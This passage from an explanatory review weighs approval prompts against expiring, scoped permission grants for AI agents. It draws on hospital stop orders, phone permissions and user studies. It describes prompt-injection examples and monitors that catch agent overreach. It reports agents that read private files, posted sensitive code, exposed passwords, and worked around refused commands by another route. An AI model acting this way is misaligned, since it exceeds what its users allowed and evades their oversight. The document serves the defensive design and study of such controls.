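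Withdrawing a permission because it has gone unused can be risky. The permission to restore a backup, for example, may go unused for a year and then be needed within minutes. Silverlock therefore has software propose removing unused permissions and leaves the decision to a person. The design also discourages widening a permission because the agent keeps running into its limits, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

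In the model, ending a grant when circumstances change comes closest to solving the problem. If software detected 80% of the relevant changes and ended the grant at once, only the other 20% would matter, and the best duration would rise from five days to 11. The developer would be safer and answer fewer renewal requests.

Silverlock gives an invented example of how this could work. Every night, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The agent starts with permission to open support cases with the processor. The report contains protected data, so once the agent collects it, software withdraws that permission before the agent can read the data. One of the ledgers contains planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this but fails, because it no longer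 has the permission that would have allowed it. It can regain that permission only in a newly authorized task. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad rule of this kind will also block harmless work.

### Stop orders in hospitals

Hospitals have long used permissions that expire. An automatic stop order ends a treatment at a set time unless a clinician renews it. One aim, according to *Should Automatic Stop-Order Policies be Used in Hospitals* (2008), is to make doctors reconsider whether the patient still needs the treatment.

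Urinary catheters, which drain the bladder, are a good test because they can cause infections and staff often leave them in longer than necessary. Meddings, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing unnecessary urinary catheter use and other strategies*, pooled 11 studies of reminders and stop orders and found that catheter infections fell by 53%. They found no significant harm from removing catheters this way.

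That figure doesn't show how much of the benefit came from expiry, since a reminder leaves the catheter in place until someone acts. The time patients spent with a catheter fell significantly in the studies of stop orders but not in the studies of reminders. This doesn't establish that expiry works better, because the estimated effect of reminders was larger, though too uncertain to rule out chance.

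Automatic expiry can also cause harm, for example when it stops a patient's antibiotics too early. *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues, 2020) studied three hospitals in Philadelphia where most antibiotic orders expired after seven days. It cites an earlier report from another setting, where a stop-order policy mistakenly ended six patients' treatment in one year. Four of the six stayed in the hospital longer, and the error may have contributed to one death.

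In Philadelphia, pharmacists began checking every order that lapsed and contacting the doctor if the lapse looked like a mistake. They contacted doctors 401 times in 13 months, and the doctors restarted the drug in 295 cases. Fifty-nine of the calls concerned dangerous infections such as sepsis, and doctors restarted 52 of those treatments. Each call took five to ten minutes.

The hospitals also encouraged doctors to use an existing 90-day order for drugs taken long-term to prevent infection. Missed doses of one such drug fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have contributed. The researchers also assumed that every gap in treatment was an accident.

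*Effectiveness and safety of mandatory antimicrobial indications and durations* (Wirtz, Burns and Lee, 2020) describes a children's hospital that had fewer problems. Doctors had to enter a reason and a duration for every antibiotic, and pharmacists reviewed treatment after 48 hours. Use of five antibiotics fell, in one case by about a quarter. Staff had to prompt doctors to renew 7.3% of orders, but only three orders (0.07%) led to accidentally missed doses, and no patient came to harm. Without the prompts, many more patients might have missed doses.

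Expiry without warning can also be safe if an unwanted lapse is unlikely to matter. *Stop in Time*, a review about newborns, describes a hospital policy that ended antibiotics in the first week of life without notifying anyone. Babies received less medicine, and adverse events did not increase. Doctors give these antibiotics as a precaution, and the policy relied on few newborns having the infection.

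Expiry doesn't always change much. At a Toronto children's hospital, an automatic stop at 72 hours for two powerful antibiotics reduced the share of courses that ran past that limit from 44% to 38% (Dash, Huynh and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Impact of Automatic Stop Orders on Prolonged Broad Spectrum Antimicrobial therapy*). Many of the remaining long courses may have been necessary, so the small drop doesn't show that doctors renewed carelessly.

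Some hospitals set the duration by the purpose of the treatment. Public Health Ontario describes a 1981 study of an order form on which doctors chose one of three purposes. The order then lapsed after two days for prevention, three for a suspected infection and seven for an established one. Under a hospital policy from Floyd, an American health system, antibiotic orders last seven days and doctors may renew them, while orders for the painkiller ketorolac stop after three days and cannot be renewed.

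The developer could borrow both ideas. Permission to edit files could last a week and be renewable, while access to the live database for an emergency repair could end after an hour with no extension. She would also need to plan for grants that expire in the middle of a job. ECRI, a patient-safety organization, warns that abruptly stopping some drugs is more harmful than giving them for an extra day. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving records between databases could leave both databases in a worse state than letting it finish. Before such a job starts, the program should therefore check that the grant will last long enough.

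### What phones have tried

Early Android phones showed a list of permissions when someone installed an app, and accepting the list allowed everything on it indefinitely. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the online group, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A grant that users accept without noticing or understanding its terms is weak evidence of what they want, however long it lasts.

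Even a careful first decision may not suit later situations. Someone may be happy to share her location with a map app while driving, but not while the phone is in her pocket. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded how apps used their permissions on 36 people's phones, then interviewed the owners (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall the participants wanted to block more than a third of requests.

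Later versions of Android asked the user when an app first needed a permission, then remembered the answer. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), the same group followed 131 people and trained software to predict their decisions from earlier answers and the current context. The software was right 96.8% of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as remembering the first answer did. Much of the problem with a remembered "yes" therefore seems to be that it ignores context, and a shorter duration would only partly fix that.

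These studies measured what people said they wanted, and a permission that someone dislikes doesn't necessarily harm them. Still, Michael and Roesner make the same criticism of some proposed systems for agents, which assume that one decision will fit every future circumstance.

Since 2020, Android has let users grant access to the camera, microphone or location "only this time", which lasts until shortly after they leave the app. Android also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has opened for a few months. A mistaken withdrawal does little harm because the app asks again, so expiry through disuse is easier to justify for a phone app than for an agent that restores backups at night.

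### Renewal is another approval request

Expiry protects the developer only if somebody thinks about the grant before renewing it. In the model, she always recognizes an outdated grant at renewal, which is optimistic given how people answer other approval requests.

Suppose she recognizes only a share q of them. An outdated grant reaches its first renewal after T/2 days on average, and each time she overlooks it, it runs for another T days. On average she overlooks it 1/q − 1 times, so the best duration becomes

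T = √(c / (k·h·(1/q − 1/2)))

When they were fresh, Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands. If the developer rejected outdated grants no more often than that, the best duration would fall from five days to about one and a half, and the total cost would roughly triple. Under the formula, a careless reviewer should be asked more often. But the formula treats q as fixed, and habituation would probably lower it as renewals became more frequent.

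The number of renewals also depends on the number of grants. Three grants that last five days each need about three renewals a week. Twenty would need four renewals a day, half as many as the eight requests that still reach the developer.

Companies already face this problem when managers periodically review which employees can use which systems. Interviewees in *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) described difficulties with the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. To judge a permission, reviewers needed to know the employee's job and why the company had granted the access.

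The researchers designed a screen that showed this context and compared it with two commercial products in a study with 340 participants. The screen made reviews more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. Better information seems to speed up reviews more reliably than it improves their accuracy. A manager who can finish sooner may be less tempted to approve the whole list, but the study didn't test people who had done such reviews every quarter for years.

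A renewal request can at least include evidence that didn't exist when the developer wrote the grant. It could show her that the agent has made 390 edits since Monday and twice tried to edit files outside the folder, and that a colleague has added a file of payment keys. The keys are the reason to reconsider the grant, and a bare request to renew permission to edit files wouldn't mention them.

In many access reviews, access continues if the manager does nothing, while an expiring grant ends unless someone renews it. Forgetting to renew a grant interrupts work instead of leaving excess access in place. The Philadelphia hospitals show that such an interruption can be serious, but for most of a coding agent's work it would be less harmful than excess access.

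The program could also let a grant lapse and ask only when the agent next needs it. Unused grants would then disappear without anyone having to judge them. But the agent would have to wait for her answer, which encourages her to approve quickly. Asking at the start of the day would avoid that, but a list of renewals makes it easy to select them all. Her employer could find out which works better by occasionally adding a plainly outdated grant to see whether she renews it.

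### Revoking a grant early

Sometimes the developer needs to end a grant before it expires. Suppose she notices at eleven that the agent is rewriting the wrong part of the checkout page.

She first has to find the right grant. Without a log that links each edit to a grant, she may cancel one permission while another still covers the same files. Some products offer no way to cancel a grant. In Claude Cowork, the only ways Michael and Roesner found to revoke access were through the computer's operating system, where possible, or by uninstalling the app. They also cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found that revocation options were often deceptive or missing.

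Canceling a grant may not stop the agent immediately, because programs often save time by remembering that they have already allowed something. If a file server rechecks a grant only once an hour, the agent could continue for up to an hour after the developer cancels the grant, and for half an hour on average. An agent that deletes two emails a second would delete 3,600 in that half hour. Checking the grant before every action removes the delay but makes each action depend on a working connection to the record of grants.

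Copies of a grant are harder to cancel. The agent may have passed part of its permission to a helper agent, which may have passed it on again. With the macaroons described earlier, every narrower copy still contains the name of the original grant, so the server can refuse them all by refusing that name. This works only if every server that accepts the copies receives the cancellation. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes cancelling permissions automatically along the whole chain of agents if one of them behaves suspiciously or its reputation score suddenly drops. A false alarm would then stop a lot of legitimate work at once.

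A grant may also end while the agent is in the middle of an action. A program that checks permission when a command starts won't necessarily stop a command that runs for 20 minutes. Silverlock's design addresses this problem when it narrows an agent's access before releasing protected data. Each part of the system stops using the old permissions, clears its saved decisions, cancels or finishes old work, and closes or rechecks open connections. The data stays locked until every part confirms the change. This is safe, but a single faulty component can halt the task by failing to respond.

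Revoking a grant cannot undo what the agent has already done. The developer can restore the checkout page from version control, but if the agent had sent out the customer list at 10:55, canceling its permission at 11:00 would only prevent further leaks.

### Access for one task at a time

Some security engineers would avoid most of these problems by having no standing grants. Under "zero standing privileges", a system issues access when a task begins and removes it when the task ends, so a thief or a misdirected agent has no leftover access to use between tasks.

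Silverlock's design is close to this school. The finance agent gets at most ten minutes of access a night, so a stolen copy of its credential would be useful for less than 1% of the day. The credential is also tied to a secret key that the agent's language model never receives, so a copy alone wouldn't work even during those ten minutes.

A short grant does less against overreach, which usually happens while the agent is working with active permissions. If the finance agent misunderstood its task, ten minutes would be enough time to do damage. In that case, the narrow scope of the agent's access protects the company.

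The school argues that issuing access for every task need not create more approval requests, because software can issue it. In Silverlock's design, a person approves a template once, such as one that lets the finance agent read two ledgers and post to one channel. The system then issues access from the template every night without further approval. To avoid approval fatigue, it refuses actions outside the template instead of turning them into prompts. People decide only on new or changed templates and on a few high-risk actions that the template already allows.

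The reply is reasonable, but the approved template is a kind of standing grant. One decision covers many future actions, and it can become outdated as easily as the developer's permission to edit the checkout folder. Although the credential expires after ten minutes, the template may stay in use for years unless someone reviews it. The two schools disagree more about how long an agent should hold access than about whether people should decide in advance.

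Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, goes further and lets software choose the permissions for each task. Companies usually give employees access by role because working out access for each task would take too long. But an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions the task needs.

Noyan trained a small language model on 500 invented office tasks and tested it on another 100. There were 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Each had a weight from 1 (least risky) to 3 (riskiest), and the weights added up to 31. The table shows how much of that total each method withheld from the agent, and how often it also withheld a permission the task needed.

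| Access given to the agent | Risk-weighted access withheld | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Those its department may use | 27.9% | 2% |
| Those the model predicts for the task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only those that pass both tests | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure includes every withheld permission, even those a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The excess access that remains is a better measure. Using the model's predictions alone, the method still granted an average of 4.9 of the 31 points. Only about 0.5 of those points were for permissions the task didn't need, so the method removed nearly all the excess access.

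It also made too many tasks fail. Before running the tests, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and that its precision, the share of granted permissions that were needed, should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. A commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission, but at that setting it gave 42% of tasks more access than they needed, compared with 23% for the small model.

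When an agent lacks a permission it needs for a task, it must give up or ask someone. An employee who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would get requests on four or five of them. That is far fewer than 120, which partly answers the concern about fatigue. But nearly all of those requests would be legitimate, because they come from the software's mistakes, so the employee could learn to approve them without reading them.

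The test included only legitimate tasks and no attacks. Noyan acknowledges that someone who can alter a task's description can get the model to grant too much. A further set of rules forbids dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and emailing people outside the company, except in departments whose work requires both. These rules made no difference in the main test because the model never granted a forbidden combination. When Noyan applied them to whole departments without the model, they blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments.

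Nearly all of those blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests, but hasn't tested, withdrawing the second permission only once the agent has used the first. Silverlock's finance agent similarly loses its access to support cases after it collects the report.

Noyan compared task-by-task access with access to everything and with access by department. Both are much broader than a well-written standing grant, such as permission to edit one folder until six o'clock, so the results don't show that task-by-task access is safer than such a grant. Narrow scope accounts for the improvement, and a standing grant can also be narrow.

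*Intelligent AI Delegation* combines the two approaches, with standing permissions for routine work and access limited to the immediate task in high-stakes fields such as healthcare. The stricter limit is there because outsiders can trick an agent with valid permissions into misusing them. An agent would qualify for standing permissions through facts that others can verify, such as its organization, safety certificates or reputation score. An agent that passes on part of its work would have to pass on narrower permissions than its own, and might need an outside check first.

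This is a proposal without experiments, and the reputation score is a weak point. The paper notes that an agent could build up a good score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, 10,000 harmless file edits are very little evidence of how an agent would handle a live database.

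## Do standing rules protect better than asking each time?

In the most direct comparison so far, people who wrote standing rules stopped less overreach than people who decided on every action. Yan ran the preregistered experiment in August 2026 with 113 American adults who work outside the software industry, and reported it in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* But the rules were much cruder than the developer's three grants, and most of them didn't decide any actions in advance.

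### Yan's experiment

Each participant supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages.

Thirty-four people approved or refused every action themselves. Another 44 had help from a model, which allowed eight actions itself and passed ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

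| | Asked every time | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided every time (margin of error 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that gap was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the groups that blocked more overreach didn't do it by refusing everything.

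With the rules, each person answered seven fewer requests and spent 13 fewer seconds, though the time difference could easily be chance. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering requests, so setting the rules took about 31 seconds. Keeping the same rules for a second day might save them around 45 seconds.

The group with model review also provides a small test of whether fewer requests make people more careful. They answered 10 requests instead of 18, and 70% of theirs were overreach instead of 39%. They refused a slightly smaller share of the overreach, though the gap is small enough to be chance. This suggests that neither habituation nor the rarity of overreach mattered much here. Eighteen requests are too few to tire most people, so the result doesn't show what would happen over a full working day.

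### Most of the rules were "ask"

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the participants still decided most cases one at a time.

The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in this group. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 went to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66. Only about a tenth of the 148 overreach actions that ran did so without anyone seeing them, which is the usual worry about standing grants. Participants had approved the rest.

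Choosing "ask" was often sensible. Before the task, Yan gave participants two examples from each category, and 53 of the "ask" rules came from people who answered the two differently. Someone might let the assistant pay a necessary fee but never buy an optional extra, and no single rule about spending fits both answers. A limit on the amount or the recipient could have settled some of these cases. Another 51 "ask" rules came from people who wanted to be asked in both examples, so narrower rules might not have changed their minds.

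Private data was different, because both of the assistant's attempts to read it were overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any required action, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category and answered the other requests as they did, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, the same as the group with model review but less than people who decided every time.

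### Why approval rose

People with "ask" rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw, while people who decided every time approved 40%. Part of this gap could exist because those most opposed to an action could block it with a "never" rule, so they received no request to refuse.

This can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, because that rate includes automatic blocks. For example, 10 of the 35 participants had a rule that stopped the assistant from reading private messages. The assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 (54%), compared with 35% of the people who decided every time.

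Some approvals were also reasonable. All 31 people who were asked to allow a call to the airport to confirm their flight did so, although the task didn't require it. Excluding these requests, the approval rates are 61% and 32%, so the gap remains.

Yan's experiment can't show why people approved more, but several explanations are plausible. Someone who has just written a rule may feel that they have already dealt with the danger. They may also take a request for approval as a sign that the assistant is obeying them, and trust it more. Or a rule about spending may lead them to ask whether they mind paying $25 instead of whether the task called for a lounge pass.

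Participants sometimes went against their earlier answers. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to a matching example, then chose "ask" as the rule and later received the request. They approved 24 of these requests. A follow-up experiment could have people write rules, then ask them about every action regardless of those rules. If they still approved more than people who wrote no rules, writing the rules would be a likely cause.

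Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would have missed the difference in protection.

### How far the result carries

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. The late recruits don't explain the result, because the gap between writing rules and deciding every time was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people in the initial sample.

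Another problem with that initial sample is that only 16 of the 94 people were in the group with rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. If each group was equally likely, chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. More people may have quit the version with the extra step, and those who finished it may have been unusual, such as by being more agreeable.

The session lasted about 11 minutes and nothing real was at stake. Such a short session showed deciding every time at its best, because nobody had spent weeks answering similar requests. The experiment also used everyday errands, which people outside the software industry can judge more easily than shell commands.

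Most importantly, the rules had no expiry and no limits on amounts, recipients or files. A "never" rule for deletion would have blocked the unwanted deletion of an old timesheet, but it would also have blocked deleting a duplicate itinerary, which the task required. The developer's three grants settle 112 of her 120 decisions because each covers a narrow class of action. Yan's result is good evidence against offering people three choices for four broad categories, but weak evidence against narrow grants.

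Real software would also have to sort actions into the categories, which Yan did by hand for the experiment. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 tools by their descriptions. With its mistakes, "never" rules would have missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Narrower permissions in ConLeash

ConLeash, Li and colleagues' program, limits permissions by the data, destination and effects involved. It is closer to a standing grant, though its permissions don't expire. Its main test used 984 work sessions, containing 3,538 actions, that a language model had written from descriptions of real tools. ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the actions that stayed within an earlier approval and caught 99.4% of those that didn't.

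Accuracy over whole sessions was lower. ConLeash got every step right in 82.6% of sessions that involved tools from several services, and in 73.9% of those that also included a violation of a user's explicit prohibition. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on inviting outsiders to calendar events because its rules couldn't distinguish internal from external email addresses.

Li and colleagues also had 16 people complete three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "allow", "deny" and "always allow" buttons. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash's permissions were limited to a particular scope, while the ordinary ones covered a whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

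These results don't show that people were safer. ConLeash responds to most excessive actions by asking the user, who can still approve them. If it catches 99.4% of such actions and people refuse a third of those, as Yan's participants with rules did, only 33% of excessive actions would be stopped. Even if people refused 60%, the total would be just under 60%, so better detection could add very little.

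Participants' liking for scoped permissions is also hard to interpret. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. If they chose folder-wide permission for the same reason, that choice would still be safer than allowing the whole tool, but they might not have considered what else was in the folder.

### The rules people write

Many people write rules that are much broader than the developer's. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had nearly as broad rules for programs such as Python.

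It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about half did.

Fatigue may be one reason. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. If fatigue is a reason, it also weakens the proposed remedy, because a tired developer who writes a broad grant increases the share of bad actions she is never asked about. In the break-even calculation, that share determines whether grants protect better than prompts.

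Even a rested developer has reason to write broad rules. A rule for one exact Python command may not match the next command, so she needs a wider pattern to avoid many prompts. But in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% of developers refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time.

Anthropic could test whether fatigue affects the rules users write by comparing those written early in a session with those the same users wrote after 50 prompts. If the later rules were broader for similar commands, fatigue would be a likely cause.

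### Predicting permissions from past choices

Software could also learn what a person would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no just this once. A model then predicted each person's decisions from their other answers and those of similar people.

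The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Always guessing "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 data requests in the test. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than that guess. Giving it the person's answers about one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

More dangerously, the model would also have shared 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share. When Wu and colleagues kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only about a quarter of requests, so a person would still have to decide the rest.

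The test left out all the one-time answers, which made up more than half of the participants' decisions, so the model was never tested on the cases that people wanted to judge individually. Yan's participants chose to judge cases individually for most of their rules.

Predicting people's choices accurately would also not ensure good decisions, because even a perfect prediction would repeat their mistakes. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time.

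The problem is worse if past approvals reflect fatigue. Software that always predicted "allow" would match 97% of Claude Code users' decisions. Software that perfectly predicted the decisions Anthropic's testers made late in a session would approve about 95% of dangerous commands. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues had at least been warned that the assistant might request unnecessary data.

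Yan suggests using past choices more cautiously. If the developer repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the software could propose a rule for that recipient and ask her to confirm it. She might confirm the rule without reading it, but it would still be narrow and visible. The software could also give more weight to decisions she made after opening the details of a request than to those she made in one second.

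### What a scope cannot catch

Even a carefully written grant can allow a series of acceptable steps that lead to an unacceptable result, as when the agent in Hossain and colleagues' scenario emails raw invoices to an approved auditor. The researchers built a monitor that records which data went into each file and compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with the user's original instructions. In scripted tests, it flagged 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. A grant has the same weakness if each action is checked against it separately.

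The monitor was also allowed to block actions while two small language models worked on tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material. Unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. However, the monitor needs a complete record. When some events were missing and it blocked every uncertain action, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

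An agent can also do something that its permission covers but its task doesn't. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Similarly, the online shop developer's agent could fix a payment bug and also rewrite the refund policy, which is in the checkout folder.

Researchers at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina measured how often agents exceed their tasks (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They developed 286 test tasks from 44 real cases and ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of agent software. The agents exceeded their tasks in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. More reasoning made almost no difference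 overall.

The researchers built the tasks around known failures and deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, so agents may overreach less often in ordinary work. A narrow grant would also have stopped some of the overreach. In one run, an agent that was supposed to find a sales target in its workspace searched outside it and read a private finance file, which a limit on folders would have prevented.

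In another case, a user asked an agent for help with a programming error and suggested consulting a forum. The agent posted a reply there containing sensitive code from the user's account. Permission to use the forum would cover this post unless the permission were limited to reading. The 19.2% doesn't measure how much overreach would remain under well-written grants, which is the figure needed to judge them.

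The results also offer some support for asking. Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. But the user was a program that refused every proposal outside the task and was not subject to fatigue. Zhang and colleagues also let the agents choose when to ask, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

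Telling an agent its limits may also help. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overreached in 17.1% of the tasks without the statement and in none of those with it. The developer could therefore show her agent the terms of its grants and also have a program enforce them. Qu and colleagues suspect that the agent was matching the text of the statement instead of working out the limits, so it might still overstep an unwritten limit.

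Standing rules may need to spell out limits that seem obvious. *SNARE* (2026), another set of tests with harmless requests, found overreach in 19.51% of tasks. In one comparison, all four agents exposed passwords or keys for a live system when asked only to move an old database to a new format.

A refusal can be too narrow as well. Another developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits. Refusing one command doesn't rule out others with the same effect. A ban on sending customer data outside the company would therefore protect the developer's list better than refusing one message.

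### The missing trial

None of these studies compares repeated approval with grants that expire and limit the details of an action, among people who use them long enough to develop approval fatigue. A trial could test this by following developers on their own projects for eight weeks, with their employers' consent.

The researchers would randomly assign developers to three groups. The first would be asked to approve each action, the second would write its own expiring grants, and the third would work under expiring grants written by the employer. Comparing the last two groups would help show whether any problem comes from the grants themselves or from having developers write them. All three groups would use the same agent and sandbox.

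The researchers could measure protection by inserting fake bad actions before the permission check, seeing whether a grant or a developer allowed each one, and stopping it before it ran. Changing the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did, wouldn't be enough, because an action that a grant allows produces no prompt. The main result would be the share of all planted actions that either a grant or a developer allowed.

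The researchers should plant some actions that fall outside every grant, such as sending the customer list to a stranger. Other planted actions should fall inside a grant but outside the task, or cause harm only in combination with earlier steps. The researchers should also ask developers whether to renew grants that are plainly outdated. They would need to track refusals of harmless actions and the total time spent on permissions, including writing and renewing grants.

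Developers who turned off the prompts would have to stay in their original group for the analysis. Otherwise the most fatigued developers would drop out of the approval group, and repeated approval would look safer than it is.

Suppose one design stops 15% of planted actions and another stops 25%. About 250 independent tests per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But tests on the same person aren't independent, because some people are consistently more careful than others. If each developer gets 20 tests, one every two working days, and a fifth of the variation in results is between people, the number of tests must increase by a factor of

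1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

That makes about 1,200 tests, or 60 developers, per group. The trial would need 180 developers in total, which is far fewer people than Anthropic's planted test, but it would need them for much longer.

The tests could also make grants look better than they are, because people find common targets more easily than rare ones. One test every two days would be about one in 240 requests for a developer who must approve every action, but one in 17 for a developer whose grants leave only eight requests a day. The researchers could check for this by testing some developers in each group less often.

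If fatigue is the main problem, the group that approves every action should stop fewer planted actions as the weeks pass, while the groups with grants should keep stopping about as many. If fatigue also affects how people write grants, the second group's grants should become broader and let more planted actions through. The third group's grants wouldn't become broader unless the employer widened them.
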